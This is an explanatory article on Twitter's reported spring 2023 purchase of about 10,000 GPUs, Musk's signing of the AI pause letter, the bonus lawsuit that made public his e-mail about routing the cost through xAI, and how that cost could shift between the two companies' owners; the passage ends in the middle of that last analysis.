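# Twitter's 2023 purchase of about 10,000 GPUs and Elon Musk's plan to pay for it through xAI

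## What Twitter bought in spring 2023, and for what

On 11 April 2023, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk had bought roughly 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train AI systems. They were for a project inside Twitter, the social media company he had owned for less than six months. The project was a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The news attracted comment because Musk had signed an open letter only weeks earlier asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models. The purchase drew attention again when a lawsuit made public a May 2023 e-mail in which Musk discussed routing the cost through xAI, a separate AI company he controlled.

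Twitter was short of money at the time. Musk had taken it over in late October 2022, in a deal worth $44 billion, and had dismissed its top managers at once. Advertisers, the company's main source of income, then began to leave. Musk cut costs hard, eventually shedding 80% of the staff by the count of Jones (2023), in *Elon Musk bought Twitter to save it from ‘falling off a cliff’*. The cuts reached the computers too. Managers wanted six to nine months to move the servers in Sacramento to a cheaper site in Portland, Oregon. According to SuperSummary's *Elon Musk*, a study guide to a biography published in 2023, Musk had a private jet turn around on 23 December 2022 and started the move then and there, with rented vans and movers who charged $20 an hour. That left Twitter with two data centers, in Atlanta and Portland. (Tesla, Musk's car company, later took over a Sacramento site, as Woo and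 Peterson, in *After Elon Musk Bashes Sacramento Data Centers, Tesla Gets One*, reported.)

The order for thousands of data-center chips was a large commitment for a company whose finances Musk repeatedly called unstable. On the day the GPU story appeared, Hetzner (2023) reported that three former Twitter executives were suing the company for more than $1 million in legal fees, the latest of several disputes over unpaid bills.

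Musk was setting up new companies in the same weeks. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and broken with it in 2018. *Elon Musk has watched Twitter plummet in value and OpenAI soar* (Mollman, 2023) describes OpenAI's rise and Twitter's decline by March 2023. Press accounts of Musk's plan for a rival to OpenAI had appeared by 28 February, including *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023). On 9 March, Musk registered xAI in Nevada under the legal name X.AI, with himself as sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages his wealth, as secretary. The Financial Times found the registration in state business records, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says*. X Corp. also dates from March 2023, and a court document revealed in April that Musk had merged Twitter, Inc. into it. The service kept the name Twitter until July.

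An AI project needs so many chips because training takes a great deal of arithmetic. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a computer compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations for each weight and each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and a trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. One chip that sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rate for a data-center GPU of that period, would need about 190 years. If 10,000 of them shared the work perfectly, they would finish in about a week, though in practice they would take somewhat longer because they must keep exchanging results. GPUs suit the task because they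 were designed for graphics, which also consists of many small calculations that can run at the same time. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs was large by the standards of 2023, but much larger ones soon followed. Booth (2025), in *Elon Musk*, put xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis at 200,000 GPUs.

### What Business Insider reported

The story came from at least two unnamed people familiar with the project. According to Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, one said the work was still in its initial phase, and another said the purchase showed Musk's dedication to it. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* supports the second view by arguing that Twitter would have little reason to spend so much on data-center-grade GPUs if it did not plan to use them for AI.

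The report put the number of chips at roughly 10,000 but was vaguer about the money. In the passage reproduced in Mui's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for New Generative-AI Project at Twitter*, the sources said that Musk "most likely spent many tens of millions of dollars". The words "most likely" mark the sum as an estimate by people who knew of the purchase, not a figure from an invoice or a contract. Tom's Hardware dropped some of that caution, writing that Twitter "has reportedly spent tens of millions", while Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, still called the amount an estimate.

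Data Center Dynamics also noted that the reports did not make clear whether Musk had bought the chips personally or through Twitter. Few other outlets mentioned this, and headlines used "Musk" and "Twitter" interchangeably for the buyer. The coverage treated the order as recent but gave no date.

Tom's Hardware reported that the GPUs would go into one of Twitter's two remaining data centers, more likely the one in Atlanta. Business Insider's sources did not know what Twitter wanted from generative AI but suggested two possible uses. One was improving search, which had annoyed Musk enough that he brought in the security developer George Hotz for a three-month internship to fix it, though Hotz left after one month. The other was producing advertising images and text for particular audiences, which would have helped with the company's most pressing commercial problem. Twitter answered a request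 for comment with a poop emoji, its usual reply to journalists under Musk, as Deccan Herald noted.

The project's recruits were better evidence that it was real. Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss were engineers from DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Babuschkin had also worked at OpenAI. Engadget reported that they were hired more than a month before the GPU story. People with that background train large models, and would have been an unlikely choice for fixing a search feature. But the press disagreed about who had hired them. Tom's Hardware described them as recruits to Twitter. Less than a week later, *Elon Musk Launches Generative AI Initiative X.AI* (2023) reported that they were apparently heading X.AI.

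Business Insider did not identify the chip, at least in its passage on cost, though secondary coverage could give readers the impression that it had. That passage gave only a general price, mentioning that Nvidia, with an estimated 95% of the market, made a $10,000 GPU for large AI models. Mui called that GPU the A100, Nvidia's standard data-center chip of the preceding years. Tom's Hardware thought the newer and several times faster H100 more likely, but said this was speculation. Data Center Dynamics observed that nobody had named a supplier. Given Nvidia's market share, it is hard to believe that the chips came from anyone else, but no source close to the purchase is on record as confirming that Nvidia supplied them.

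### Whether the price adds up

At $10,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $100 million. "Many tens of millions" suggests a lower total, perhaps $50 million to $90 million, or $5,000 to $9,000 a chip. A discount of 10% to 50% would explain the difference. Tom's Hardware said that large companies get special rates when they order thousands of units. That is generally true in the trade and makes a discount near 10% quite believable, but the site had no information about the rate Twitter paid.

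The H100 fits the reported cost much less well. In April 2023 the retailer CDW was selling one version for as much as $30,603, and resellers on eBay asked more than $40,000, according to Tom's Hardware. At CDW's price, 10,000 would cost $306 million. Twitter would have needed a discount of more than two thirds to get below $100 million, when demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. Nvidia later sent X about 12,000 H100s originally meant for Tesla, worth some $500 million according to Entrepreneur's *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips*. That is over $40,000 a chip, with no sign of a steep discount, although that total may have been calculated from a market price. So either Twitter's spring order consisted of A100s or something comparable, or the anonymous sources put the cost far too low. The A100 seems the better guess, but it relies on the cost estimate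 it is supposed to explain.

Twitter might also have paid only a deposit by April, or bought a mixture that included older, cheaper chips. Business Insider's sources, as quoted, mentioned neither. Or the cost estimate might have come from the same $10,000 list price, loosely rounded down. The two figures appear in adjoining sentences of the story, and a source who knew the quantity but not the contract would have had little else to base an estimate on. In that case there is no discrepancy to explain, and the cost estimate adds no information to the number of chips.

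All these sums cover only the chips. A working cluster also needs servers, fast network links, power and cooling, so the whole project would have cost more than the GPUs.

### A Twitter project or a separate company

Musk was soon asked about the reported 10,000 GPUs in an interview on Twitter Spaces, the service's live audio feature. He replied that "everyone and their dog" seemed to be buying GPUs, and added, "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs." Tom's Hardware took this as confirmation. Musk did confirm that Twitter was a buyer, which the original story had left uncertain, but he did not confirm the quantity, the price, the maker or the existence of a language model. His mention of Tesla and everyone else also made the purchase sound routine.

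The Financial Times reported that the AI venture would be separate from Musk's other companies, and that it might train its model on Twitter's content and use Tesla's computing resources. Musk was also sounding out investors in SpaceX and Tesla about funding it. Tom's Hardware noted that this was hard to reconcile with Business Insider's report that the project belonged to Twitter. If both accounts were right, Twitter was buying AI hardware while Musk was seeking funding for a separate AI company.

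Walter Isaacson, who followed Musk closely during this period for a biography published in September 2023, clearly presents the AI company as separate from Twitter. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract published in Time magazine, describes a visit in March to the Austin house of Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. Musk talked about the danger of AI and how little time was left for Twitter, and concluded, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." He had personally recruited Babuschkin but intended to run the company alone. Isaacson counts it as the sixth company under Musk's direction and lists Twitter among the other five.

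The aims differ as well. By Isaacson's account, Musk gave Babuschkin's team three goals in April, the month of the GPU story. They were to build a bot that could complete a programmer's code, then a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT series, and in the long run a general intelligence that could reason and would seek the truth. The goals did not include search or advertising. The anonymous sources may have been guessing at the purpose from inside Twitter, where those were the obvious needs. There may also have been two sets of plans, one for the social network and a more ambitious one for the new company, with some of the same people involved in both.

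In Isaacson's account, Twitter is chiefly a source of data. Its archive held more than a trillion posts and grew by 500 million a day, and Musk told Isaacson that its value for AI became apparent only after the takeover. In January 2023 Musk held late-night meetings with engineers on how to charge outsiders for access. Isaacson adds in passing that Tesla and Twitter together could supply "the datasets and the processing capability" for Musk's AI plans, which is the closest the extract comes to discussing the chips. Neither the extract nor SuperSummary's chapter summary mentions an order for GPUs, their number or who paid, though the summary is only a few sentences long and could easily have left this out. Isaacson agrees with the press that a language-model project existed and about Babuschkin's role in it, but disagrees about which company it belonged to. The extract is not evidence for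 or against the purchase itself.

### Delivery and use

GPUs ordered in spring 2023 were not installed that spring, because demand exceeded Nvidia's production. In July, the week after he publicly launched xAI, Musk told Tesla's investors that the carmaker might not need to build its own supercomputer if Nvidia could deliver enough GPUs. "But they can't, because they have got so many customers," he said (Fortune, 2023). The public record does not show when Twitter's chips arrived or whether all 10,000 did.

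The best evidence of where the GPUs may have gone comes from a tax negotiation. Mathews (2025) obtained the agreement through a public-records request and reported on it in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment*. In 2023 Twitter planned to buy generative-AI equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It asked Develop Fulton, an economic development agency in the Atlanta area, for a property tax discount, playing Atlanta off against Portland. Business Insider's story had named the same two sites. xAI joined the talks in 2024, and the parties reached a ten-year agreement on 26 December 2024. By then X and xAI had together bought $700 million of equipment for the Atlanta center. According to the documents, the equipment was for training AI products for the X platform, "including large language models and semantic search", which is close to what the anonymous sources had suggested in April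 2023.

The match in place and purpose makes it plausible that the spring order ended up in Atlanta, but does not prove it. The $700 million covers purchases up to late 2024 and is several times the likely cost of the original chips. Mathews could not even establish whether the GPUs diverted from Tesla had gone to the same building.

The link to Grok, xAI's chatbot, is weaker still. Grok first appeared as a premium feature on X, and Musk used X's servers and staff to build it, according to Platformer's *How Musk is borrowing from X to build Grok*. Kwanza Hall, the chairman of Develop Fulton's board, told Mathews that xAI had talked about using the Atlanta center at least partly to train Grok, but he was describing talks held in 2024, after the first Grok models had come out. xAI thus used X's hardware at some stage, but neither account identifies the 10,000 GPUs of spring 2023 as part of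 that hardware, and it remains unknown whether the first Grok models ran on them.

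## Signing the pause letter while buying the chips

The GPU report attracted criticism mainly because Musk had signed the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shortly before it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, wrote and published the letter. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop immediately, and "for at least 6 months", training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

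The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use those months to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, rules on liability, and a system for tracking very capable models and "large pools of computational capability". The letter said, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general," and suggested that researchers make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

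### The order of events

Musk had the idea of a rival model before the letter. On 17 February 2023 he posted "What we need is TruthGPT", as gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* shows. He registered xAI on 9 March, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March and was public by the morning of 29 March, when *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported Musk's signature. Business Insider published its story about the chips on 11 April. Two days later, in an interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News that aired on 17 April, Musk announced TruthGPT as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and an alternative to ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).

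The exact dates of Musk's signature and the GPU order are missing. Musk must have signed by 29 March, but the order may have come before or after he signed. Either way, the six-month pause the letter asked for still had more than five months to run when the purchase became known.

According to the Nevada filing, Musk incorporated xAI 13 days before the letter's printed date, so he already had an AI company, at least on paper, when he asked other companies to stop. Some later accounts reverse this order. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), for example, wrote in their live coverage of Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI that he signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI.

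### The charge of self-interest

Almost immediately, Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter* (2023) argued that some of the people calling for a pause seemed to be acting in their own interest. OpenAI made the fullest version of this accusation two years later, in counterclaims against Musk, who had sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk "quietly created" xAI and then, days later, "noisily supported" a moratorium on anything more advanced than GPT-4. By its account, the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, above all Musk, caught up.

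This argument is strong because the letter set the limit at GPT-4. A pause above that level would have stopped OpenAI, which had just built GPT-4, and perhaps a few others close behind, but it would not have affected a newcomer until its own models were that good. Meanwhile, Musk was assembling what a newcomer needs: a company, researchers from DeepMind and, at Twitter, thousands of GPUs. He did not announce xAI until July, when he called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). According to OpenAI, Musk's lawyer demanded confidential company documents a few weeks after the letter without mentioning the new competitor.

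OpenAI, a rival, made these allegations in a lawsuit, and they are partly exaggerated. It called the incorporation "clandestine", but Nevada's business records are public, and the press had been reporting Musk's plan since February. Musk also didn't choose the limit that would have suited him. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

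OpenAI's account of these weeks omits the 10,000 GPUs, although they make the charge more concrete, since a company that exists only on paper can't train a model. But the chips strengthen the case only if Twitter bought them to train a model that would compete with OpenAI's. Buying them just to improve search and advertising would conflict little with the letter. Musk's May 2023 e-mail about paying for them through xAI makes the search and advertising explanation harder to accept.

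A jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle why Musk signed the pause letter.

### What the letter restricted

The simplest defense of Musk is that he did nothing the letter asked people not to do. The letter asked for a halt to one kind of training run and did not mention buying hardware, founding a company or training smaller models. The institute took the same narrow view in its FAQ of 31 March, which describes the call as "specific" and aimed at a very small group of companies able to train such systems. The FAQ appeared before the GPU story, so it was not a response to Musk's purchase, but its reasoning applies to it.

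Two other passages of the letter are harder to reconcile with buying 10,000 GPUs. One calls for governments to track large pools of computing power, which treats such clusters as a matter of public concern. The other quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced efforts should at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and adds, "We agree. That point is now." Twitter was not among the most advanced efforts, so the proposed limit did not strictly apply to it. Still, anyone who endorsed the limit and then added a large new cluster went against its spirit.

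How much the distinction between buying and training matters depends on what the chips could have done in six months. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the FAQ calls the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power. By that measure, it depends on how long 10,000 GPUs would have needed to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It labels the estimate low-precision. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that GPT-4 took 67 times as much computation as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so this also gives 2.1 × 10²⁵. The match is only weak confirmation, because it is so close that OpenAI's lawyers may have used Epoch's data.

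Nvidia's A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The H100 can perform at most 989.4 trillion, according to the reference notes of Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, for models in which half the numbers in the weights are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them, a condition that ordinary training does not meet.

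Real clusters run well below the maximum, and 35% is a reasonable assumption for a new team. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), H100s training a model of GPT-3's size reached 34% in January 2024, and better software raised this to 54% by December.

At 35% of its peak speed, one A100 sustains about 109 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would sustain 1.09 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and take about 220 days to complete the run's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same number of H100s would sustain 3.46 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in about 70 days, or about 90 days with the slower version of the H100 that plugs into ordinary servers.

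OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). On the assumptions used here, training it in that time would have required 22,000 to 25,000 A100s, more than twice the number of chips Twitter reportedly bought.

H100s could have passed the total computation used to train GPT-4 in well under three months. A100s, the likelier purchase given the reported cost, would have done about 82% of that computation in six months. They might still have been enough, because they would have just reached the total with 43% utilization, or if GPT-4 took a fifth less computation than Epoch estimates.

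Timing was a tighter constraint than computing power. Counted from 22 March, the six-month pause would have ended on 22 September. To finish by then, a training run on A100s would have had to start in mid-February, before the letter existed, and one on H100s by about 14 July. Chips ordered that spring, when Nvidia could not meet demand, were unlikely to be running as a complete cluster by mid-July. But the letter asked for a pause in training, so a laboratory would have breached its terms by starting a run intended to surpass GPT-4, even if it could not finish within the six months.

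There is no sign that Musk's companies did so. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, after the six months were over. The earliest xAI model on Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations is Grok-2, from August 2024, which used 3.0 × 10²⁵. The purchase was therefore compatible with the letter's terms, though a cluster of that size could have been used to train a model at or above the limit if the pause had lasted much longer than the six-month minimum.

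Answering a question about other countries, the institute wrote in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". The remark also applies to xAI, which took more than a year to train a model above GPT-4's estimated total.

### Wanting a pause and preparing for its failure

Musk could consistently sign the letter and still build up capacity in case other laboratories refused to pause. The letter asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, so signing it did not commit one company to stop alone. Each laboratory might prefer a general pause to a general race, but one that paused by itself would fall behind without slowing the others. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called this "sort of a collective action problem" in a March 2023 interview quoted in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

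This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could sincerely do both, but it fits Musk's own explanation less well. He told Carlson that Google and OpenAI were the main players and that the world needed a third option, Gizmodo reported. *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that TruthGPT "might be the best path to safety", because an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. That is a reason to build the model whether or not anyone pauses, and Musk had called for TruthGPT more than a month before the letter, so he was not just insuring himself against the letter's failure. Unlike a leading company, he would also have given up nothing by agreeing to the pause, because his own project had barely begun.

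Musk has since said that he expected the call for a pause to fail. At the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023, he said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and that he had wanted to state his view for the record. After Grok's release in November, an X user pointed out the contrast with the letter, and Musk replied that he had signed it "knowing it was futile", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*. At the trial on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had also signed, Lopatto and Robertson reported.

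Musk made all these remarks after the criticism had begun, but his pessimism is believable. Pichai thought in March that the letter was probably meant to start a conversation, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable". If Musk thought so too, he can hardly have counted on the letter to hold OpenAI back, which makes the most calculating version of the charge, that he signed it to slow a rival, much less plausible. His signature would also be less impressive, because it is easy to support a pause you don't expect to happen. His pessimism also doesn't explain why he kept quiet about xAI, since readers of a letter about a dangerous race would have wanted to know that a prominent signatory was about to enter it.

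With the jury out of the room, Musk's lawyer argued that AI posed a real risk of extinction. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, answered that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", Piedmont Exedra reported.

The dates and the purchase show that Musk asked others to hold back while his own companies prepared to compete, and that he did not mention xAI when he signed. His motive is harder to establish, because a man who feared AI and distrusted his rivals would have acted much like one who wanted to slow them down. Private messages from March 2023 might help distinguish the two motives. The date of the order might also help, since ordering chips only after other laboratories had ignored the letter would fit better with preparing for its failure. A general pause would have been the clearest test, because Musk would have had to choose between joining it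 and using the chips to go beyond GPT-4, but no such pause took place.

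## The May 2023 e-mail and the lawsuit that made it public

In May 2023, about a month after the GPU story, Musk wrote an e-mail about paying for the chips through xAI. It became public as an exhibit to a court filing in *Schobinger v. Twitter*, a lawsuit over unpaid employee bonuses. This general description of the e-mail leaves out Musk's exact words, the addressees, any sum, and the message he was answering, so it is impossible to tell whether he was reporting a decision, giving an instruction or describing something he hoped to do.

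Even so, the e-mail adds to the press accounts. Business Insider relied on anonymous sources, and Musk's public reply about "everyone and their dog" did not mention xAI. Musk wrote the e-mail himself about two months before he publicly announced xAI, and in it he connected the new company with paying for the chips.

### The bonus dispute

Mark Schobinger, Twitter's senior director of compensation until he left in May 2023, sued Twitter on 20 June in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of himself and other employees. The suit alleged that the company had promised to pay 2022 bonuses at 50% of their target amounts under its annual cash bonus plan, and then refused to pay them (Rosenblatt, 2023, *Elon Musk’s Twitter promised employees at least half their bonuses last year*).

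Twitter asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had made at most an oral promise, which was not binding. In December 2023 he refused. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a breach if proved. Chhabria decided that they would, but Schobinger still had to prove that Twitter had made the promise and broken it. Some of the coverage mistakenly treated the ruling as a defeat for Twitter on the facts. Du (2023), in *Twitter ruling means even uncontracted bonuses must be paid*, reported that a judge had found that Twitter "violated its contract".

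He never got that far. In August 2024 he asked the court to let him represent a class of about 2,200 employees, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Schobinger v. Twitter, Inc. et al*. X, as the company was by then called, replied in September that Schobinger himself had cancelled the bonuses. There was evidence that he had at least advised Musk against paying them, which was awkward for someone suing because they weren't paid. At a hearing in October, Chhabria told Schobinger's lawyer, "I seriously wonder if perhaps you've put him in legal jeopardy." Later that month he called Schobinger "the worst possible candidate" to represent the class.

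X then asked the court to sanction Schobinger for what it called a frivolous motion. Schobinger answered that X had refused to let him change the motion or withdraw his claims. In May 2025 the court allowed him to drop the suit and rejected X's request, so the case ended without a trial or a finding on whether Twitter owed anyone a bonus.

Schobinger's troubles damaged his position as a representative of people whose bonuses he had argued against, but they have little bearing on the e-mail, whose value as evidence depends on Musk having written it.

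### Why GPUs would come up in a case about bonuses

If Twitter made a binding promise to pay the bonuses, whether it could afford them should not matter much. A company owes what it promised under a contract even if it is short of cash or has other bills. On that view of the case, Musk's spending on chips is irrelevant.

The GPU purchase becomes relevant if Twitter had some discretion over the bonuses, as employers often do under such plans. California law requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, so a court would want to know why Twitter had withheld the money. If Twitter claimed it could not afford to pay, the court would have reason to examine its other purchases.

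The bonuses would probably have cost an amount of the same order of magnitude as the GPUs. Anonymous sources estimated that the chips cost "many tens of millions" of dollars. If that means $50 million to $90 million, it comes to between $23,000 and $41,000 for each of the 2,200 people in the proposed class. An employee with a salary of $150,000 and a target bonus of 20% would have received $15,000 at half the target. If that was typical, the bonuses would have cost $33 million in total, less than the low estimate for the GPUs. The salary and the target are only illustrative, but they show why a lawyer for the employees might want a judge to compare the two expenses.

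X could also have used the e-mail to argue that the chips were not a luxury Twitter had chosen over its staff, if xAI was going to pay for them. Schobinger's side could have answered that an expense Musk could move elsewhere was no reason to withhold bonuses. Both arguments depend on whether Musk described the transfer as settled and on when Twitter had to pay the supplier.

The GPU passage may also have become public by accident, without either side relying on it. Lawyers usually file an e-mail whole, even when they need only a sentence of it, and the chips may have come up in a longer exchange about budgets or pay.

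### Who filed it, and when

Documents that companies hand over to their opponents in a lawsuit normally stay private until one side attaches them to a filing. A lawyer therefore chose each exhibit, and the messages before and after it may never appear. Knowing who chose the May 2023 e-mail, and for which motion, would help explain what it was meant to show.

The e-mail may well have been filed with the class certification papers of August and September 2024, when both sides were arguing about who had decided against the bonuses and why. It may instead have been filed in a dispute over documents. Schobinger sought communications among Twitter's managers and the company's financial records, but a magistrate judge refused his request in January 2025. Because Musk discussed a large expense in the e-mail, Schobinger might have attached it to suggest that more like it existed. If he did, it did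 not persuade the magistrate judge, though the refusal could have been due to timing or the breadth of the request.

Who filed the e-mail would also have mattered under the rules of evidence if the case had gone to trial. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But a plaintiff may use a chief executive's words against the company, and Musk was still Twitter's chief executive in May 2023. X would have had a harder time using his e-mail in its own favor to prove anything that had already happened. It could still have used the e-mail to show what he intended at the time, because the rules make an exception for statements of intent.

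### From a stated plan to a payment

That exception goes back to an 1892 Supreme Court case, *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*. Insurers disputed whether a body found in Kansas was John Hillmon, whose life they had insured, or a man named Adolph Walters. Walters had written letters saying he meant to travel with Hillmon. The Court held that a jury could consider the letters as evidence, though not proof, that he went, because a man who says he intends to make a journey is more likely to have made it.

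By the same reasoning, Musk's e-mail makes it more likely that xAI paid for some or all of the chips. It is much stronger evidence than the same proposal from a junior manager would be, because Musk ran Twitter and was the sole director of xAI, so he did not have to persuade an independent executive at the other company.

Twitter had apparently already ordered the chips, and xAI was two months old. To take on the cost, xAI needed the money, and both companies had to record the change in their accounts. Musk could have dropped the idea when his finance staff or lawyers explained what it involved, or xAI could have paid for only part of the order. The e-mail was written before any of this happened, so it cannot show whether xAI paid or how much.

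The e-mail's wording would help narrow down what happened. If Musk gave the people who handled Twitter's payments an amount and a date, the e-mail would be close to an instruction, and a transfer probably followed unless someone stopped it. If he only told an adviser that xAI ought to pay, the e-mail would be much weaker evidence of a transfer. If he wrote that xAI had already taken over the order, the e-mail would be direct evidence that it had, though he could have been mistaken about the details.

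Mathews found that Twitter began the Atlanta tax talks in 2023 and that xAI joined them only in 2024. If xAI had taken over the spring order, it might have been expected in the talks from the start, so its absence is some evidence against a complete transfer in 2023, but little evidence about a partial one. However, the talks covered a much larger program of purchases, and the company that housed the machines could have negotiated over the tax regardless of who had paid for them.

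The e-mail is also weaker evidence of what the chips were for than it may seem. A plan to charge xAI suggests that Musk wanted the chips for xAI's models, which is probably the simplest explanation. But Twitter was short of cash, and Musk might have wanted a new company with new investors to pay for equipment that Twitter would also use. Much of the difficulty with such an arrangement arises when one company pays and another benefits.

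No court is known to have examined the arrangement. The rulings that Law360 reported between April 2024 and May 2025 dealt with a deposition, the proposed class, access to documents and the end of the case, and none of its summaries mentions GPUs or xAI. Chhabria's decision to let the bonus claim proceed did not depend on who paid for the chips. The e-mail's presence in the court file therefore does not mean that a judge endorsed its contents. Showing that xAI paid, how much, and on what terms would require invoices, bank records or an agreement between the two companies.

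## Moving the cost between two companies that Musk controlled

It mattered which company paid for the chips because Twitter and xAI had different owners in May 2023. Musk held roughly three quarters of Twitter, though he never published an exact figure. The rest belonged to investors who had joined his takeover, including Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey, and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

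Twitter also owed its banks about $12.7 billion from the takeover. SpaceX, which now owns Twitter and xAI, gave the terms in its *S-1/A*, a registration statement it filed in June 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. The banks had a first claim on nearly all of Twitter's assets, which would normally include its GPUs, so they too had an interest in what Twitter gave up and what it got in return.

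Much less is known about xAI's ownership. Musk was its sole director and had announced no outside investors by May, so he probably owned all or nearly all of it. xAI sold $750 million of preferred shares to investors other than X during 2023, but SpaceX's accounts do not show in which months.

### The 25% stake

In November 2023, Musk said that X's equity investors would own 25% of xAI (Fortune, 2023). He did not say whether they would hold the shares directly or through X, or whether they included him.

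X itself held 250 million of the 1 billion Series A shares, the first class of preferred stock that xAI sold, at $1 each. That was 25% of the class but probably a smaller part of the company, because xAI had other shares as well. In December 2024 investors paid $21.65 a share in a funding round that, according to Outlook Business' *Musk's xAI Buys X at $33 Billion Valuation*, valued xAI at about $50 billion. This implies about 2.3 billion shares. Subtracting the 862 million that xAI sold to investors in 2024 leaves about 1.45 billion, of which X's 250 million would have been roughly 17%. X's investors may have received more shares directly. Teslarati, relaying a Financial Times report in November 2024, wrote that they had 25%.

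Who held the stake matters a lot. If X held a quarter of xAI and Musk held three quarters of X, then most of the stake was indirectly his, and X's minority investors had only a quarter of it, or 6.25% of xAI.

### How xAI could have borne the cost

The simplest method would have been for xAI to buy the chips from Twitter at cost. Suppose, for illustration, that Twitter paid $100 million for them, that Musk owned 75% of Twitter and all of xAI, and that the chips were worth $130 million when xAI bought them. Twitter would lose $30 million on the sale, and its minority investors would bear a quarter of that, $7.5 million. Musk would lose $22.5 million as an owner of Twitter but gain $30 million as the owner of xAI, leaving him $7.5 million ahead. If the chips were worth only $80 million, Twitter would gain $20 million, and the minority investors would gain $5 million at Musk's expense.

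The minority's loss is the amount xAI underpaid, multiplied by the difference between the minority's share of Twitter and its share of xAI. If X already held a quarter of xAI and Musk held the rest, the loss in the first case would fall from $7.5 million to about $5.6 million. If the minority investors held 25% of xAI directly, they would lose nothing, because they would gain at xAI what they lost at Twitter. But Musk announced the stake six months after the e-mail, and nobody has shown that he had promised it in May.

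If Twitter had leased the chips to xAI, it would still have owned them, had to pay the supplier at once, and borne the risk that newer chips would make them obsolete. Twitter's main bank loan cost about 12% a year. At that rate, xAI would have had to pay about $33 million a year for four years to cover a $100 million purchase. Rent of $25 million a year would have totaled $100 million, but would have been worth only $76 million at the start of the lease. If the chips were worthless when the lease ended, Twitter would have given xAI a $24 million subsidy, $6 million of it from Twitter's minority shareholders.

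xAI could also have reimbursed Twitter without taking ownership. If Twitter kept the chips for its own use, this would have been a gift from Musk, worth $25 million to the minority on a $100 million order. If xAI used them in Twitter's data center, repaying the purchase price would have left out the running costs. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs might draw 8 to 10 megawatts, which at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $5 million to $6 million a year for electricity alone.

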